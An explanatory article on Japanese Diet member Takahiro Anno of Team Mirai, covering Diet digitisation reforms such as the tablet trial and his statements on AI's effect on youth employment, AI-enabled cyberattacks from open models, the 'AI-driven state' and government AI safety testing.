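|---|---|
| AI for legislative staff | Subcommittee discussed it in October |
| Less paper, handouts online | On the agenda, talks unfinished in November |
| Laptops and tablets in full sittings | Trial planned for January to March 2027 |
| Remote attendance | Not on the subcommittee's agenda |
| Screens instead of paper time signals | Subcommittee discussed it in November |
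| Electronic petitions | Subcommittee discussed them in October |

It is hard to tell who argued for what in the subcommittee, because members spoke off the record for 114 of the 128 minutes of its first five meetings. Team Mirai attends only as an observer. Apart from the chairman's announcements, the minutes contain just one exchange, in which Kazuko Muto of Team Mirai asked how to prepare for the next meeting and an LDP member replied. Mirai Gikai therefore has no record of the debate to explain.

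Tablets are the clearest success so far. J-CAST ニュース's *安野貴博氏、自民の本会議場タブレット案に「うおおおおお」 7月には超党派で提言* (2026) reported that in late October the LDP drafted its own proposal to allow them in full sittings but limit their communication functions, whereas the study group had wanted internet access. By 24 November the leading members of the lower house's steering committee had agreed to a trial, with full use to follow if it causes no particular problems.

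Anno can claim only part of the credit. Tamaki had been asking for tablets to be allowed for almost eight years, against objections as late as 2024 that they "lacked dignity", according to J-CAST ニュース's *衆院本会議でタブレット解禁へ 玉木雄一郎氏「ようやく」7年10か月越し* (2026). He had raised the issue again in February 2026, and Takaichi had offered the government's cooperation if the Diet wanted it. The study group added a detailed plan carrying the names of seven parties. Its co-leader Taira also chairs the LDP's own team on lower-house reform, which made him an especially useful partner for an opposition member with one vote.

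Anno welcomed the decision as a step forward for the digital Diet. The trial covers only the lower house, so his 11 colleagues there will be able to take part, but he won't.

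## What has Anno said in parliament about AI and its risks?

In the Diet, Anno has warned that AI may take young people's jobs and could soon give many more people powerful hacking tools. In both cases he worried that the effects might arrive before the government was ready. He still wants Japan to use much more AI.

The Diet had already taken that position when it passed Japan's AI law in May 2025, two months before Anno's election. The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026), a briefing on the government's AI system, describes the law as encouraging innovation while dealing with risks. The law sets no fines for AI developers. In a resolution attached to the law (2025), the House of Councillors told the government to consider both the benefits of adopting AI and ways to minimise the risks.

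### Jobs

On 8 July 2026 Anno told the upper house's digital committee that he had three questions about AI, and began with jobs. He cited a Stanford University study from 2025 on the occupations most exposed to AI, such as customer service and software development. In the three years after ChatGPT came out in 2022, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by about 16% relative to other occupations.

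Anno told the committee that many of the computing students he talks to are worried and have a slang word for it, *gyurareru*. The word turns "singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, into a passive verb, roughly "to get singularitied". He asked the labour ministry which statistics it used to track AI's effect on employment, in how much detail and over what period. If the statistics weren't good enough, he wanted continuous monitoring of the occupations most exposed to AI, so that the government could retrain people and help them change jobs in time.

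The ministry answered that there had been no major effect so far, including among the young, J-CAST ニュース reported. However, the statistics might not detect one. Japan's monthly Labour Force Survey covers about 40,000 households, which by a rough estimate include only a hundred or so software developers aged 22 to 25. A fall of 16% would mean about 16 fewer people, a change that the survey's random variation could easily hide. Many Japanese companies also hire graduates once a year and assign them to jobs afterwards, so an effect may first appear in smaller recruitment plans rather than as a drop in any one occupation.

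The American figure is also hard to interpret, because slower hiring can produce a relative fall without layoffs, and technology companies were already cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. But monitoring would be useful even if the study is wrong, since better data would also show if the fear was exaggerated. Deciding what to do if the data confirm the fear is harder, because retraining takes months or years, and AI may become able to do the new job in the meantime.

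A week later, on 15 July, Anno debated Prime Minister Takaichi. The leaders' debate is normally open only to opposition groups with at least ten members in one house, and Team Mirai now had 11 in the lower house. The House of Councillors' notice of the debate (2026) lists Anno and five other leaders but not the topics they raised, so it doesn't show whether he discussed AI.

### Cyberattacks

In April 2026, Anno told the Diet that AI models as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, might spread within as little as a few months. Anthropic, an American AI company, restricted Claude Mythos that month because of its skill at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

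On 6 October he wrote on X that this had now happened, according to ITmedia's *チームみらい安野氏「サイバー攻撃能力の高いAIモデルが拡散」* (2026). His example was GLM-5.3, released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai, which he rated as almost equal to Mythos. It is an open model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic can refuse a customer or cut off a hacker.

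The model was released only four months after Anno's warning, so he was right about the pace if his rating of the model is correct. However, that rating is his own, and "as little as a few months" could fit a wide range of release dates.

Attacks on Japanese companies, local governments and public infrastructure became more serious from late September, according to Toyo Keizai Online's video interview with Anno, *【チームみらい・安野氏に聞く】サイバー攻撃「新型AI」の猛威はこれから* (2026). Anno had also pointed to a series of data leaks in his post on X. This does not show that the attackers used GLM-5.3.

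In the interview, recorded outside the Diet on 21 October, Anno said he expected the worst attacks from new AI were still to come. He argued that companies should consider planned shutdowns and that public bodies should improve the pay and conditions they offer security specialists. He also said that "white hat" hackers, who look for flaws to get them fixed, have much less freedom in Japan than abroad. Probing a system without its owner's permission can be a crime in Japan even if the hacker only means to report a weakness.

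Better pay is the easiest of these to defend, since the state competes with private companies for the same few people. A planned shutdown gives engineers time to repair a system before someone attacks it, but a hospital can't close for long. Giving well-meaning hackers more freedom would expose more flaws, but the law would need a way to distinguish them from criminals who claim good intentions.

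### The "AI-driven state"

Team Mirai campaigned in 2025 on AI as a source of growth. In its election bulletin entry, the party promised to use AI and other technology to bring out the potential of every industry, and backed self-driving vehicles and automated tax returns. According to *政策マニフェスト 要約版*, the summary of its manifesto, the party planned to first make quick gains from basic digitisation, then make the tax, education and health systems easier to adapt, and finally invest the money saved in families and long-term growth.

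The last step depends on the first two saving money. Government software doesn't always do that, as Anno's own criticism of the advice chatbot Govbot suggests.

The aim of an "AI-driven state" in Team Mirai's 2026 manifesto does little to distinguish the party from the governing LDP. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a white paper on AI policy, makes the shift to an AI-driven state a new national goal. It proposes redesigning industry, public services and daily life on the assumption that AI is available everywhere. In December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi also ordered that more than 100,000 officials be given access to Gennai, the government's AI system, from May 2026.

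This common ground makes it easier for Anno to work with the LDP, but it also makes his own contribution less clear to voters. So far he has mainly contributed technical criticism, such as his challenge to Govbot.

The aim is also hard to reconcile with his question about jobs, because AI often raises productivity by letting an organisation do the same work with fewer people. Japan's shrinking population eases the conflict. The Digital Agency argues that the country can't maintain its public services without AI, because there won't be enough workers. But a shortage of carers does little to help young programmers, who trained for different work.

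Anno has made larger claims outside the Diet. In a television interview broadcast on 26 July 2026, he said AI could change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*. "We have become able to procure thinking intelligence cheaply," he said, and he expected this to change the state and affect policy in many fields. The LDP's white paper similarly describes intelligence as a new kind of infrastructure.

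The Industrial Revolution made later generations far richer, but it also ruined many hand weavers, who didn't live to see most of the benefits. If Anno is right that AI will bring change on that scale, better employment statistics are a very small part of the response needed.

A state that relies on AI also raises the question of who is responsible for its decisions. The specialists who opposed the AI fact-checker in 2025 feared that a governing party could misuse a seemingly neutral tool, and the same concern applies to software that helps decide who gets a benefit. Someone has to choose what the software should prioritise, and that is a political choice even if the code is public. Anno has said of his manifesto tools that they show him the range of opinion and he makes the decisions. That can work for a party leader editing one document, but no minister can check millions of individual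 cases.

### Safety testing and loss of control

In these statements, Anno doesn't say how the state should test powerful AI models, or whether people could lose control of a system more intelligent than they are. The slang he quoted in July alludes to superintelligence, but he was asking about employment. He also doesn't discuss disinformation in his Diet statements on jobs and cyberattacks, though he had defended the fact-checker before he was elected, and the founding agenda of his cross-party study group included deepfakes and election interference.

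The government has moved further on testing. Takaichi wants to expand Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body set up in February 2024 to work on safety evaluation, towards 200 staff. On 10 July 2026, two days after Anno's question about jobs, she promised to strengthen the institute and review the AI law so that the government can evaluate advanced AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). She named cyberattacks as one of the new risks.

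The legal review may matter more than the number of staff, because even a large institute can't properly test a model that its developer won't share. Many of the strongest models belong to American companies, and a law without fines puts little pressure on them. AISI will also have to recruit specialists, and Anno says public bodies treat them much worse than private companies do.

In 2025, before Anno joined it, the upper house addressed loss of control of AI in a resolution that asked the government to promote research on AI alignment. The resolution defined alignment as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and aims. Such resolutions have no legal force, so the government decides how much research follows.

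The Communist Party has gone much further. On 1 October 2026 its Diet members asked Takaichi to press the United States, China and other countries to halt or ban development of the most advanced AI, the party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗 reported in *最先端ＡＩ開発停止・禁止 米中など開発国に要求を* (2026). Five days later Anno posted his own warning about AI and hacking, and the measures he went on to discuss were defensive.

Japan can carry out defensive measures like Anno's by itself, but a halt would need the agreement of rival powers, including China. An agreement among Western countries alone would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3. A halt would also delay better tools for finding and fixing flaws, and it couldn't withdraw the open models people have already downloaded.

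But Anno's April warning also supports the Communists' case. If dangerous abilities spread within months of first appearing, defenders have only months to prepare for each new generation of models. Slower development would give them more time, which higher pay and fewer restrictions on hackers would not, though both would help them prepare.
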